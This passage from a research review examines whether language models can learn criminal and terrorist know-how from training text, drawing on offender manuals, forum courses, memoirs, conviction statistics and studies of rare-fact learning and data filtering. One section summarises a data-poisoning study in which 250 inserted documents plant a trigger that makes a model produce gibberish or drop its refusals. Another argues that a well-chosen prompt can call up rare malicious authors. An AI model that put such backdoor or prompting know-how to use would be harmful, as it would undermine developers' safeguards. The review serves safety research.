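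Such a model is not restricted to people whose writing it has seen. It might predict the work of a researcher more able than any in the corpus, because the prompt implies that such a person exists. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect pure imitation learning to go beyond the people imitated. A predictor of humans would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do. They regard this as an advantage, since developers could get more useful work from a system that still predicts only people. But it also means that the limit is the ability of the best person who could exist, rather than the best person in the data, so the rarity of skilled offenders in the corpus is much less reassuring.

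The argument is about a very accurate predictor, and real models may be far less accurate. A novelist can invent a brilliant surgeon without being able to perform surgery, and a model asked to predict what an unprecedented expert would write may likewise produce the expert's confident tone and little else. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a user can't get something from a model if it could never have been observed in a way that brought it into the training data. A skill that left no trace in writing would therefore stay out of reach, though one that left indirect traces might not.

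In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reject the ceiling because developers train a model on almost all sources of written text, so it could plan with a breadth of knowledge that no single person has. Michael Cohen argues elsewhere that imitation is probably safe from the risk of extinction. The two positions are compatible, because a model can know more than any individual without knowing how to do something that nobody has ever done.

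*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on records of chess games sometimes played better than every player in the data. Players make different mistakes, while good moves recur, so a model that always picks the most probable move can avoid many individual errors.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect more closely, using simulated experts who wrote short texts about a fictional world. In one experiment, each expert knew a fifth of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the texts of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another, the experts specialised, and each knew as little as 1% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was still almost perfect.

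The second result requires that experts write mostly about what they know. For two authors, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on both can outperform each of them only if

average over questions *x* of [*r*(*a*, *x*) − *r*(*b*, *x*)] × [*g*(*a*, *x*) − *g*(*b*, *x*)] > 0

Here *r* is how well an author answers question *x*, and *g* is the probability that a passage about *x* comes from that author. Suppose a plumber scores 0.9 on boilers and a poet scores 0.2. If the plumber writes 80% of the text about boilers, that topic contributes 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If the poet writes 80% instead, it contributes −0.42, because the poet's mistakes outnumber the plumber's correct statements.

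Lawful science and engineering largely meet this condition, because specialists publish far more on their subjects than outsiders do. Crime probably does not meet it, since novelists, journalists and boastful forum members write a great deal about bombings, for example, while successful bombers write very little. Pooling should therefore give a model a strong command of the lawful knowledge an offender might misuse, but a much weaker one of the know-how only offenders have.

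A model may also infer things that no author stated. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could recover knowledge that a developer had removed from its training data, if hints remained in other documents. A model trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities could say that the city was Paris, without writing out any reasoning. Every document in that training set gave a clue to the same hidden fact, but in an ordinary corpus the clues would be scattered among billions of irrelevant pages.

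### Knowing the parts without joining them

A model that has learned all the facts needed for an answer may still fail to combine them. In their hardest experiment, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required one fact from each of two experts, neither of whom could have answered alone. The model recalled the individual facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with the 20% achievable by guessing from patterns in the text. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

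Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found an even sharper divide. They taught four models invented facts, such as whom a character had married and where the spouse was born, then asked where the character's spouse was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly. They did well when they could reason step by step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They could answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one was a real fact from their original training.

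These failures are weak protection, because models now routinely write out their reasoning and have improved even when they don't. In January 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test in which Gemini 3 Pro had to combine real facts without writing out its reasoning. It correctly answered 60% of questions that involved two facts and 34% of those that involved three.

The remaining gap is between answering a question and completing a project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, the guidance for each has a 95% chance of being right, and one bad step ruins the result. The guidance for all 20 steps would then be right only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would be right about 82% of the time. The chance of success would be higher than these figures for a user who can notice a failed step and try again, and lower for one who carries out good guidance badly. The ability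 to notice and correct mistakes may therefore matter more than the accuracy of the first answer.

Reasoning also cannot replace the physical part of the work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to information is one step in a longer process, and that a biological plan harms nobody until someone has physically made something. It concludes that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. That conclusion is now old, but the need for the other steps does not depend on how good the models are.

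### Four questions that divide the two cases

Much of the evidence that could settle the dispute is not public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes AI's real effect on weapons development as unclear, because of secrecy, bans on testing and a need for better evaluations. Details of what malicious actors have tried, and where they got stuck, are confidential to prevent misuse. Researchers can nevertheless investigate four narrower questions on which the two cases give different answers:

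- **What do offenders write?** If they publish reliable methods, the defenders' reply fails at once. If they don't, it still has to deal with the lawful text that Barot used.
- **Do models learn rare text?** A working method that appears in a handful of documents adds no danger if training leaves no usable trace of it.
- **Do models hold the relevant knowledge?** They might have it even if they learned little from rare documents, because they can combine common ones and gain further skill from reinforcement learning.
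- **Can users turn a model's answers into skill?** Brent and McKelvey's conversations leave this open, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that it is the hardest part.

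## What offenders write down and how reliable it is

Criminals and terrorists write more about their work than the defenders' reply suggests. Al-Qaeda compiled manuals, thieves have published autobiographies, and in 2011 a member of an online forum set an exam in bomb-making. But the most capable offenders have good reasons to keep quiet, and many who do write care more about winning followers, admiration or buyers than about accuracy. The written record is therefore a poor sample of what offenders know. It contains much more about their lives and beliefs than about methods that work.

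### Seven kinds of text

The people who produce this record have very different motives, and several of them are not offenders at all.

| Kind of text | Who writes it, and why | What it usually leaves out | Main reason for doubt | Likely route into a training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group manuals and compilations | Trainers and veterans, to preserve knowledge and teach recruits | Whatever the trainer demonstrated in person | Later readers have no trainer to correct them | Copies on websites and in archives |
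| Propaganda magazines | An armed group's media staff, to win support and encourage attacks | Practice and supervision | Persuasion matters more than accuracy | Reposted issues, and quotations in news and research |
| Commercial "forbidden" manuals | Authors and publishers, for sales or notoriety | Evidence that the author has used the methods | A book can sell without working | Scanned copies |
| Forum tutorials | Self-declared experts, for ideology and status | Private messages and the expert's identity | Readers cannot check the expertise | Open threads easily, closed forums rarely |
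| Memoirs and life histories | Former or imprisoned offenders, often with an editor, to explain themselves or air a grievance | Crimes that could still bring charges | Self-flattery and faulty memory | Very easy for books out of copyright |
| Court records | Judges, lawyers and investigators, to settle guilt | Technical detail that the case does not need | They cover only people who were caught | Published judgments and press reports |
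| Research interviews | Academics, to explain crime | Technique that the research does not need | Interviewees may lie or boast | Openly available articles and books |

The last column gives estimates based on how easily someone can copy each kind of text, not counts of documents in real corpora. Developers filter their data, so a particular model may not have been trained on a text that anyone can download. Some of the instructional material is video, so a text corpus leaves out anything the instructor shows without describing.

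### Manuals and magazines from armed groups

Al-Qaeda's manuals are the best evidence that people with real skill do sometimes write it down. Stenersen recounts that the organisation began to compile its knowledge in the 1990s. Its first and most famous compilation was an encyclopaedia meant to preserve for later generations everything that fighters had learned in the Afghan war against the Soviet Union. A man with a diploma in computer science digitised it, which kept it in circulation long after the camps had closed.

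At least one al-Qaeda author was an expert. Tarek Mahmoud el-Sawah had experience with explosives from Afghanistan and Bosnia before al-Qaeda hired him as a trainer. He then received specialised training from its chief bomb-maker and advanced training from another instructor. He taught recruits from June 2001 and also wrote a 400-page manual.

Al-Qaeda was unusual at the time in having camps in a country whose rulers tolerated it. It had many recruits to teach and less reason than a hidden cell to worry about the police finding its papers. Stenersen notes that written records usually contain less than practitioners know, and that al-Qaeda taught the rest through explosives courses in the camps. Around 1999 and 2000, it also taught future leaders some of the theory by letter, but they learned practical skills in camps and at the Taliban's front lines. Anyone who finds one of these manuals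 today, or any model trained on it, therefore gets only the written part of the training.

Armed groups have also taught through periodicals. *How terrorist groups 'learn'* (Mumford, 2015) summarises a British Academy conference at which a historian described *An t'Óglách*, the IRA's newspaper during the Irish War of Independence, as a primitive "distance learning course". It printed articles on military education for volunteers who had none. Mumford compares it with modern jihadist magazines, which he considers important outlets for both tactical lessons and political messages. These two purposes can conflict, because an editor who wants to inspire readers has a reason to make an attack look easy and little reason to mention how often such attacks fail.

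The leaders of a movement may prefer not to give detailed instructions. In June 2011 al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri released a video urging followers to attack in the countries where they lived. The video contained praise for earlier attackers and a list of target types, but little about how to train or what weapons to use. Its most specific advice was to take security seriously, and it referred viewers to online manuals for this. Stenersen thinks al-Qaeda probably left out the details on purpose, because a campaign of this kind is more frightening when nobody knows who will attack or how.

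Others slowly filled some of the gap. The instructional videos that began to appear on jihadi websites around 2006 came from individual sympathisers, Hezbollah and Hamas, not from al-Qaeda's official media companies. Stenersen found that one weapon from the Iraq war took more than five years to get from the battlefield to an instructional video on a jihadi forum. The footage apparently came from a Shia militia, and members of a rival Sunni forum had put their own logo on it. She suspects that armed groups could have shared such things much faster but had not tried.

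Once a method is online, it can reach people with no connection to the group that developed it. Mumford reports that in 2015 a senior police officer in Northern Ireland warned that dissident republicans had used the internet to study the Taliban's version of the same type of weapon. The warning did not establish that the dissidents could build one.

### Manuals for sale and ideas from fiction

A commercial manual can sell even if its instructions don't work. Many buyers presumably want the thrill of owning a forbidden book and will never try anything in it, and those who try and fail are unlikely to ask for a refund. In ordinary technical publishing, reviewers, employers and angry customers expose bad handbooks, but these manuals get almost no such scrutiny.

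But extremists do use such books. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) covers 223 terrorists in the United Kingdom. About 6% had given others material support online, for example by selling a well-known manual of this kind.

Even fiction can give an attacker ideas. Timothy McVeigh, whose truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, reportedly drew on right-wing literature that included a novel. He then carried out experiments on an abandoned farm. Stenersen cites him as someone who learned mainly through his own efforts. A developer who removed every manual from a corpus would probably leave the novels in, but McVeigh apparently needed to experiment as well as read.

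### A bomb-making course with 19,198 views

Of the written sources covered here, forum tutorials most resemble a school, and Stenersen followed one from beginning to end. On 20 April 2011, a member of the jihadi forum Shumukh al-Islam opened a thread on explosives and poisons for complete beginners. He presented himself as a go-between for a more senior instructor, whose name had appeared on jihadi forums since at least 2006 and on several widely shared manuals. Nobody outside the forum knew who either man was, and several people may have used the senior instructor's name.

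The go-between posted lessons, set homework and answered questions, some in private messages that Stenersen could not see. The members treated both teachers with great respect and called the senior one "Professor". A forum administrator pinned the thread. Stenersen takes this as a sign that the course was genuine, since regular members were always watching for spies and impostors.

After two weeks, on 5 May, the go-between announced that the professor had lost his internet access and that there would be a short break. He resumed the next day and taught the remaining lessons himself. By 21 May he had posted all eight lessons of the first part and two of the second. Then he disappeared, and nobody took over.

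The thread had 324 replies by that date, including the teacher's own posts. Only nine of the 58 members who posted did so regularly, and six took the exam at the end of the first part. Stenersen estimates that there were ten or twenty active participants at most. The thread had 19,198 views by November and 21,325 in February 2013, when it was the most viewed in its section even though the teaching had stopped almost two years earlier.

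By November, six students had answered the exam, one for every 3,200 views of the thread. Even if keen students opened the thread many times, only a small fraction of its readers took the exam. A written exam also tests whether a student has understood the lesson, not whether he can build anything, and Stenersen could not find out what the six did offline.

Some readers may never have wanted to go further. Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson (2017), in *Same Kind of Different*, quote the researcher Gilbert Ramsay, who suggested that extremist life online can give people reasons not to get involved in violence, because it offers "pleasurable practices of its own". On this view, following a bomb-making course could be a hobby that replaces violence instead of preparing for it. The view counts alone can't distinguish hobbyists from people who went no further because they were frightened, lazy or stuck.

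Stenersen calls such courses marginal but warns against ignoring them. They had improved since 2008, when instructors usually offered either documents or videos but seldom both. She also cites research showing that well-run distance teaching can be as effective as classroom teaching, and argues that lone attackers would be a greater threat if armed groups taught online as systematically as commercial colleges do. The course failed because its teacher was unreliable, a problem somebody could fix.

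A thread like this would be poor training text for a language model. The ten lessons were scattered among more than 300 other posts, much of the teaching was in illustrated documents and video clips outside the thread, and some of the corrections a struggling student needed were in private messages.

### Memoirs of terrorists and thieves

Terrorists write autobiographies surprisingly often. *108 terrorist memoirs, analyzed* (Shapiro, 2014) mentions one from 1978 by Abu Iyad, the head of the Palestine Liberation Organization's intelligence wing, who was widely believed to be an organiser of Black September. Shapiro focuses on the weaknesses that memoirists accidentally reveal about their organisations. *In Their Own Words?* (Altier, Horgan and Thoroughgood, 2012) also recommends such books, with some methodological cautions, as evidence of how terrorists see the world, make decisions and run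 their groups. Such evidence is very useful to a psychologist but would not help much with a technical problem.

Thieves are sometimes more forthcoming about technique. *The Professional Thief*, by Edwin Sutherland and Chic Conwell (1937, reissued in 1988), covers the working habits of pickpockets, shoplifters and confidence men, and in it Conwell explains how he learned to steal. Sutherland, a criminologist, drew on Conwell for much of his work on how thieves learn from one another. Chic Conwell was Sutherland's name for a man who, according to the Chicago Distribution Center, was probably a Chicago criminal known as Broadway Jones.

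Sutherland checked Conwell's account with other thieves and with the police, according to a blog review, *The Professional Thief by Edwin H. Sutherland*. The review also notes that much of what Conwell described was already dying out in 1937. It is a weak source, written by someone who bought the book to help with writing thieves into a story, but both points are plausible. Gerber (2015), in a review of the book, observes that later scholars have mostly valued it for its contribution to Sutherland's theory of how people learn crime. Modern criminology texts used to train a model would therefore probably contain the theory far more often than the techniques.

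Hapgood's *The Autobiography of a Thief*, from 1903, is easy to obtain. It is out of copyright in the United States, so any developer who wanted old books for a corpus could include it. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, recorded 593 downloads in a single month. The book's subject, a former pickpocket and burglar, had just finished his third prison term and wanted to expose conditions in two state institutions, partly out of revenge and partly, the editor believed, from a real sense of injustice, so several of the later chapters are about prison and a madhouse. The book's information about stealing is well over a century old.

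Thieves' accounts also suffer from vanity. Katz (1970), in a review of Bruce Jackson's *A Thief's Primer*, discusses a convict called Sam, who forged cheques for ten years and then made his living breaking into safes. Jackson interviewed Sam in a Texas prison and called him moderately successful. Jackson warned that Sam was describing the world "in which he thinks he moved" and balancing what he had done against what he aspired to be. Sam considered himself a true professional and looked down on other criminals. Katz used Sam's own story to estimate his earnings at between $5,000 and $15,000 in a good weekend. Jackson added footnotes with comments from other convicts and a prison official, which gave readers some protection against Sam's exaggerations.

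All three stories reached print because a writer or an academic took an interest in the thief. Jackson met his thief in prison, and Hapgood met his soon after the man's release. A thief who never goes to prison and never meets a sociologist is much less likely to leave a life story.

### Court records and interviews

Court records are the most trustworthy written source on offenders. When sources conflicted, Gill and colleagues gave the most weight to court transcripts and related documents, and they also rated sworn statements and indictments reliable. They rated terrorists' own statements only somewhat reliable, because terrorists may have reasons to lie. Newspapers ranked lower, and personal blogs ranked last. But most of their information came from press reports, which are much easier to find than court files.

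The reliable sources contain little instruction, however. A court often doesn't need a full explanation of the method to decide whether the defendant planned an attack. Taylor and colleagues point out that prosecutors do not necessarily present every detail of what police found, and that journalists report only what they consider relevant or interesting. Gill and colleagues could often establish that an offender had learned something online, but could not consistently determine which websites he had used or exactly what he had read. The police and intelligence files that might contain those details are closed.

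Academic interviews leave out technique for a different reason. The researchers who questioned prisoners in Quebec about their mentors wanted to know about contacts and earnings, and Kenney wanted to know how militants learn. Neither project needed to describe methods in enough detail for a reader to copy them. A corpus probably contains many accurate accounts of crimes that only outline the method.

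### Why skilled offenders keep quiet

Anything an offender writes down can become evidence, and anyone who reads it may be an informer. The trainer that the three-man cell in Ohio found was an undercover FBI agent. More careful offenders seem to leave less text behind. Among the plotters in Gill and colleagues' data who chose military targets, only 7.4% had communicated online with people who shared their ideology, and the researchers suspect that these plotters were better at security.

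Offenders may also want to keep their methods secret to protect an advantage. A burglar who publishes a new trick helps rival burglars and warns lock makers. A capable group can share its skills in private instead. Mumford reports that the Provisional IRA offered training to armed groups in Spain, Colombia and South Africa. Training given in person may leave no text for a model to learn from.

The rewards for writing depend much less on skill. A believer may write to win converts, a forum expert to be called professor, a publisher to sell books and a former prisoner to get revenge. None of them has to be good at crime. Some are, as el-Sawah's manual shows, but readers usually can't tell which.

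Even a moderate difference in willingness to write can distort the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 offenders are highly skilled, and that 2% of them write about their methods, compared with 10% of the others. One skilled offender and 95 others would then be writing, so the highly skilled would make up 5% of offenders but only about 1% of the writers. Abreu and colleagues' work on pooled knowledge suggests that this is a bad mixture for a model to learn from.

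Counting authors can be misleading, though, because people copy what others have written. About 15% of the offenders in Gill and colleagues' sample had spread propaganda online, mostly other people's work. A few had tried to publish manuals on firearms and explosives. One offender had 17,779 computer files of ideological material, 1,152 of them with extremist content. A corpus could therefore contain many copies of one competent manual and only one copy of each worthless one. One speaker at Mumford's conference also argued that modern jihadist groups exchange technical knowledge more easily than their political and religious ideas.

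### How many convicted terrorists learned online

The strongest evidence that written material matters to terrorists comes from counts of how many used it. Gill and colleagues studied people whom British courts convicted of terrorism offences, or who died carrying out an attack in Britain, from 1990 to 2014. They left out Irish republicans, whose internet use the press rarely mentioned. Two researchers read everything publicly available about each person and recorded whether they had done various things online.

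Of the 223 offenders, 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do. Among those from 2012 onwards, the figure was 76%. About a third had used online resources to prepare for an attack, including instructional videos and magazines as well as manuals. One in ten had used the internet to overcome a specific obstacle in their planning.

The offenders with the most to learn were the most likely to have learned online. Gill and colleagues compared groups by their odds of having learned online, meaning the number of people who did divided by the number who did not. Among people who plotted an attack, those who chose explosives had 3.34 times the odds of those who chose other methods. Plotters with government targets, which are usually better protected, had 4.5 times the odds of those who planned to attack civilians. People who committed unarmed assaults were less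 likely than others to have learned online. We would expect this pattern if offenders look things up because they need to know them.

In the study, learning online seems to accompany personal contact more often than it replaces it. The odds of online learning were more than four times as high among offenders who also dealt face to face with others in their movement. Plotters who had attended a training camp were also more likely to have learned online. It is uncertain whether lone attackers rely on online learning more than members of a cell do, because the paper reports that they do in its results but states the opposite in its summary.

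Taylor and colleagues doubt that all of this activity counts as learning. A crude search may confuse the searcher, and someone who downloads a huge archive may never find the useful page. A plotter might also go online to check something that someone else had already told him. They say the findings need independent replication.

One of the examples supports their doubts. Gill and colleagues include the two men behind the attempted car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 among the offenders who used the internet to get past an obstacle. The men had researched online how to make their devices, but what they found was not enough. Kenney used the same failed bombings as an example of education without practical experience. Only 14% of the convictions in the whole sample were for completed attacks, so the 54% cannot be read as a success rate.

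The count could also be too low. Newspapers seldom report that a terrorist did not use the internet, so Gill and colleagues treated missing information as a "no". Taylor and colleagues note that if one member of a cell downloaded a manual and printed it for the others, only that member might appear in the data as having learned online. The data also end in 2014, before most of Islamic State's activity on social media and long before chatbots.

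The number of offenders did not increase much from year to year during the sharp rise after 2012. In an earlier study of terrorists who acted alone, Gill and Corner also found that more and more of them were using the internet, but that this was not increasing their numbers. They concluded that the internet had changed how these people learned and communicated, without necessarily making them more capable.

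## Whether a model learns what is rare in its training data

Reliable writing by offenders about their methods makes up a tiny part of any large corpus, and defenders of imitation infer that it will hardly affect a model. But rarity can make a model unlikely to write like a murderer unless asked to, and it can separately keep the model from learning what a murderer knows. A well-chosen prompt can overcome the first effect but not the second.

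### How a prompt calls up a rare author

Imagine the corpus as a mixture of different types of author. Type *i* wrote a share *w*ᵢ of the text, and *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that an author of that type would write the passage *x*. Before it has read anything, an ideal predictor gives each type a weight equal to its share. After a prompt *x*, Bayes' rule changes the weight of type *i* to

*w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*) / [*w*₁ *p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂ *p*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ *p*ₙ(*x*)]

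The predictor then continues the passage by averaging what the different types would write next, using the new weights.

Suppose poisoners wrote one millionth of the corpus. With no prompt, the predictor would write as a poisoner about once in a million attempts. Then suppose a user types something that a poisoner is a million times more likely to write than anyone else. In the formula, the poisoners contribute one millionth times a million, which is 1, and everyone else together contributes almost 1. The poisoners' weight is therefore about one half.

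A factor of a million sounds enormous, but it builds up quickly because the factors for successive words multiply. If each word of the prompt is on average twice as likely to come from a poisoner, 20 words are enough. If each is only 15% likelier, it takes about 100 words, roughly a paragraph. Making poisoners a thousand times rarer would add only ten words to the shorter prompt. Rarity therefore limits how often malice appears unprompted, but does very little to stop a user from calling it up. (Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but that protection has nothing to do with rarity.)

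Hubinger and colleagues also treat a prompt as evidence, and they stress that a user can supply only text, not the facts behind it. For example, writing "New York Times" above an article is weaker evidence than showing that the article appeared on the newspaper's website.

Criminal expertise raises the same difficulty. A prompt whose author claims to be a master safe-breaker could come from a real one, a novelist or a boastful amateur. Suppose the pretenders wrote 20 times as much text as the experts and were just as likely to write the prompt. With the earlier figures, the experts contribute 1 to the formula, the pretenders 20 and everyone else 1. The experts' weight is then below 5% and the pretenders' about 91%. To give the experts more weight, the prompt would have to contain something that only an expert would write, which a novice would struggle to provide.

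In a real model, *p*ᵢ is also only an estimate of how a type of author writes. A model can probably imitate a poisoner's tone and aims well, because it can learn them from thrillers and news reports. But it can supply the poisoner's know-how only if it has learned it, whether from poisoners' own writing or from a chemistry textbook.

### Share and count

A share of one document in a million amounts to 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. If a developer makes the corpus ten times larger without changing the mix, the share stays the same and the count rises to 10,000. Whether a model learns from those documents depends on which matters more, the share or the count.

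Training adjusts a model for a rare passage just as it does for a common one, but later adjustments for other passages may undo the effect. If the effect fades slowly, learning should depend mostly on how many times the passage appears. If it fades quickly, the passage has to appear often relative to the rest of the training data.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey how models lose or distort rare knowledge. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the causes include a diluted training signal, interference between the things a model stores, and compression of the model after training. Badhe and colleagues also warn that common evaluations hide how models perform on rare material. A model could have an excellent average score and still be unreliable on the obscure details that matter to a particular project.

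Counting documents is also hard because many may be copies. Developers often delete duplicates before training, so only one of a thousand identical copies of a manual might remain. Summaries, translations and quotations are more likely to survive, and they may teach a model more than exact copies because they put the same facts in different words.

### How often a fact must appear

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made early measurements of how a model's accuracy varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions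 correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

To test whether rare questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with human annotators who could see the relevant text. The humans did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell greatly on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the model had done badly even before the deletion.

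These results support the defenders, but they probably make learning look slower than it is. A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 documents by hand and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Ten "relevant" documents might therefore state the fact only three or four times.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers invented facts and inserted them into the training text, so they knew exactly how often each one appeared. Their models were very small by current standards, with 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

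Larger models need fewer repetitions to learn a fact. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) removed text that overlapped with its test questions from a corpus, then inserted facts between 10 and 10,000 times. Larger models reached their best performance with fewer repetitions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses obscure facts to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret, which would not work unless larger models tended to know rarer facts.

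Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. They extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to do well on them. The estimate is based on increasing size alone, so it is a poor forecast for later models with better data and training.

*KoAGE* (2026) tests how well five models from 2025 and 2026 know new Korean words and compares the results with the number of documents that mention each word. The typical word had only 6 to 14 mentions, depending on its age. Accuracy was higher for words with more mentions, which confirms that frequency still matters in current models. The models also knew older words better than newer ones with the same number of mentions. But the researchers counted mentions in their own corpus, not in the models' training data. A word with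 six recorded mentions may have appeared far more often in training, so the results do not establish that six documents are enough for a model to learn a word.

There may be no single number of documents that is enough for a model to learn a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats learning a fact as a matter of degree, because a model may recall it in response to one question and not another. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what a model learns can change abruptly with its size or the proportion of knowledge-rich text in its training data. It also links a model's size to how often a fact must appear before the model starts to learn it. If this holds for ordinary corpora, a somewhat larger model could readily learn a fact that a smaller one misses almost entirely.

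A popular fact can also make a related obscure one harder for a model to retrieve. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which models factual recall as a joint result of model size and topic frequency, cites earlier work on this effect, called "knowledge overshadowing". It could be a real obstacle to learning criminal technique. If films and novels repeat a method that doesn't work, a model may produce that method even though the correct one is also in its training data.

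These studies mostly test short facts, not long procedures. If a model has already learned most of a procedure from common text, whether it learns the rest depends on how often the remaining details appear, not how often the whole procedure does.

### What 250 documents can teach

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that seems to contradict the defenders' claim about learning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) examines whether someone could plant an unwanted behaviour in a model by adding documents to its training corpus. The model was supposed to write normally until its input contained a particular trigger phrase, then produce gibberish.

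They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), so the largest models got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 of their documents and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

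The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. As the corpus grew, the number of documents needed stayed about the same, so their share of the text fell greatly.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. It also appeared when they further trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will ignore something just because it is a tiny fraction of the corpus.

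Learning a trigger is simpler than learning a skill, however. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, all paired the same phrase with gibberish, and almost any gibberish counted as success. In a technical procedure, many different things have to be right.

For the other behaviours in the study, the added documents mainly teach the model when to use an ability it already has. A model that switches to German on cue must already know German, and one that answers a harmful request after a trigger can mostly draw on existing knowledge. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow range of behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more documents.

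*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for research on memorisation, gives a different result for other kinds of text. Researchers inserted passages into the training data of models with 8 billion parameters. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the passages less well than models trained on 100 billion, so diluting the passages in more text reduced memorisation. Smaller models could also forget passages that stopped appearing partway through training. However, larger models needed fewer copies of a passage to memorise it.

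It is unclear why dilution mattered in one study and hardly at all in the other. Model size cannot fully explain this, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of text for models of the same size. Dilution may have mattered little in their study because the trigger appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so other text would have done little to change what the model had learned about it. Even so, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. A rare account of a criminal method is probably more like the passages in *Hubble*, because its words appear in many other documents, some of which contradict it.

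### What disappears when developers remove the text

Removing text before training tests more directly where dangerous knowledge comes from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They compared several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. One was trained on an unfiltered corpus of about 550 billion tokens, and the others on versions of that corpus without the documents a filter had flagged.

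The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list. The terms came from 24,453 biology documents that other researchers had assembled as a relatively harmless stand-in for weapons-relevant knowledge. A less strict version used a trained classifier in the last phase of training to keep documents that the list had flagged by mistake.

The researchers then tested the models with questions from a standard set about this kind of biology. Ordinary multiple-choice scores are misleading here, because always picking the longest answer would get 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also presented each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. In this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering left their general knowledge largely unaffected.

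This suggests that the models, at least at this size, got their knowledge mainly from text about the subject rather than by working it out from the rest of the corpus. The filter targeted a field of science, not the writings of terrorists, so lawful scientific text appears to have been the main source. This gives the defenders less reason to take comfort in how little offenders write. But the questions were also about science, so the test could not show whether the models had learned tricks that only offenders know.

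The experiment also does not prove that the knowledge came from a handful of documents. The strict filter removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training. Many of them were probably irrelevant, since in the last phase the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the list had caught. To find out how few documents are enough, researchers would have to put small numbers of them back and test the models again.

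In earlier studies, removing toxic text from a corpus sometimes made models less able to resist harmful requests after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does not reliably prevent general tendencies, such as being rude or trying to help with a crime, because these need no precise knowledge. They expect it to work better for specific technical facts, which come from a small part of the corpus. If they are right, developers can use filtering more effectively to keep criminal methods out of a model than to prevent harmful intent.

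Filtering out whole documents may still leave a good deal of dangerous knowledge in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for such knowledge. It trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters to compare removing entire documents about medicine with removing only the medical words and passages wherever they appeared.

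When documents were removed from the training data, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as ordinary models trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. When individual passages were removed instead, the fraction was less than 1/7,000, and the resulting models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did not do noticeably worse on the other subjects tested, including biology.

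The large difference between the two methods suggests that models learn a lot from short medical passages in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford give an older example, GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages in 2019. Some of those pages contained a few French phrases, and the model learned basic French from them. Common French words appear in many such passages, but an obscure technical detail may not appear in any. A corpus with no criminal manuals could still contain parts of several criminal methods in news reports, court judgments and novels.

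Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, with larger filtered models falling further behind unfiltered models of the same size. However, even the largest model in the study was small. Rathi and Radford also found that errors in labelling the text reduced the benefit. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) likewise identifies accurate labelling as the main difficulty, and reports earlier work in which filtering failed when researchers had identified only half of the harmful examples.

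### Facts that no document states

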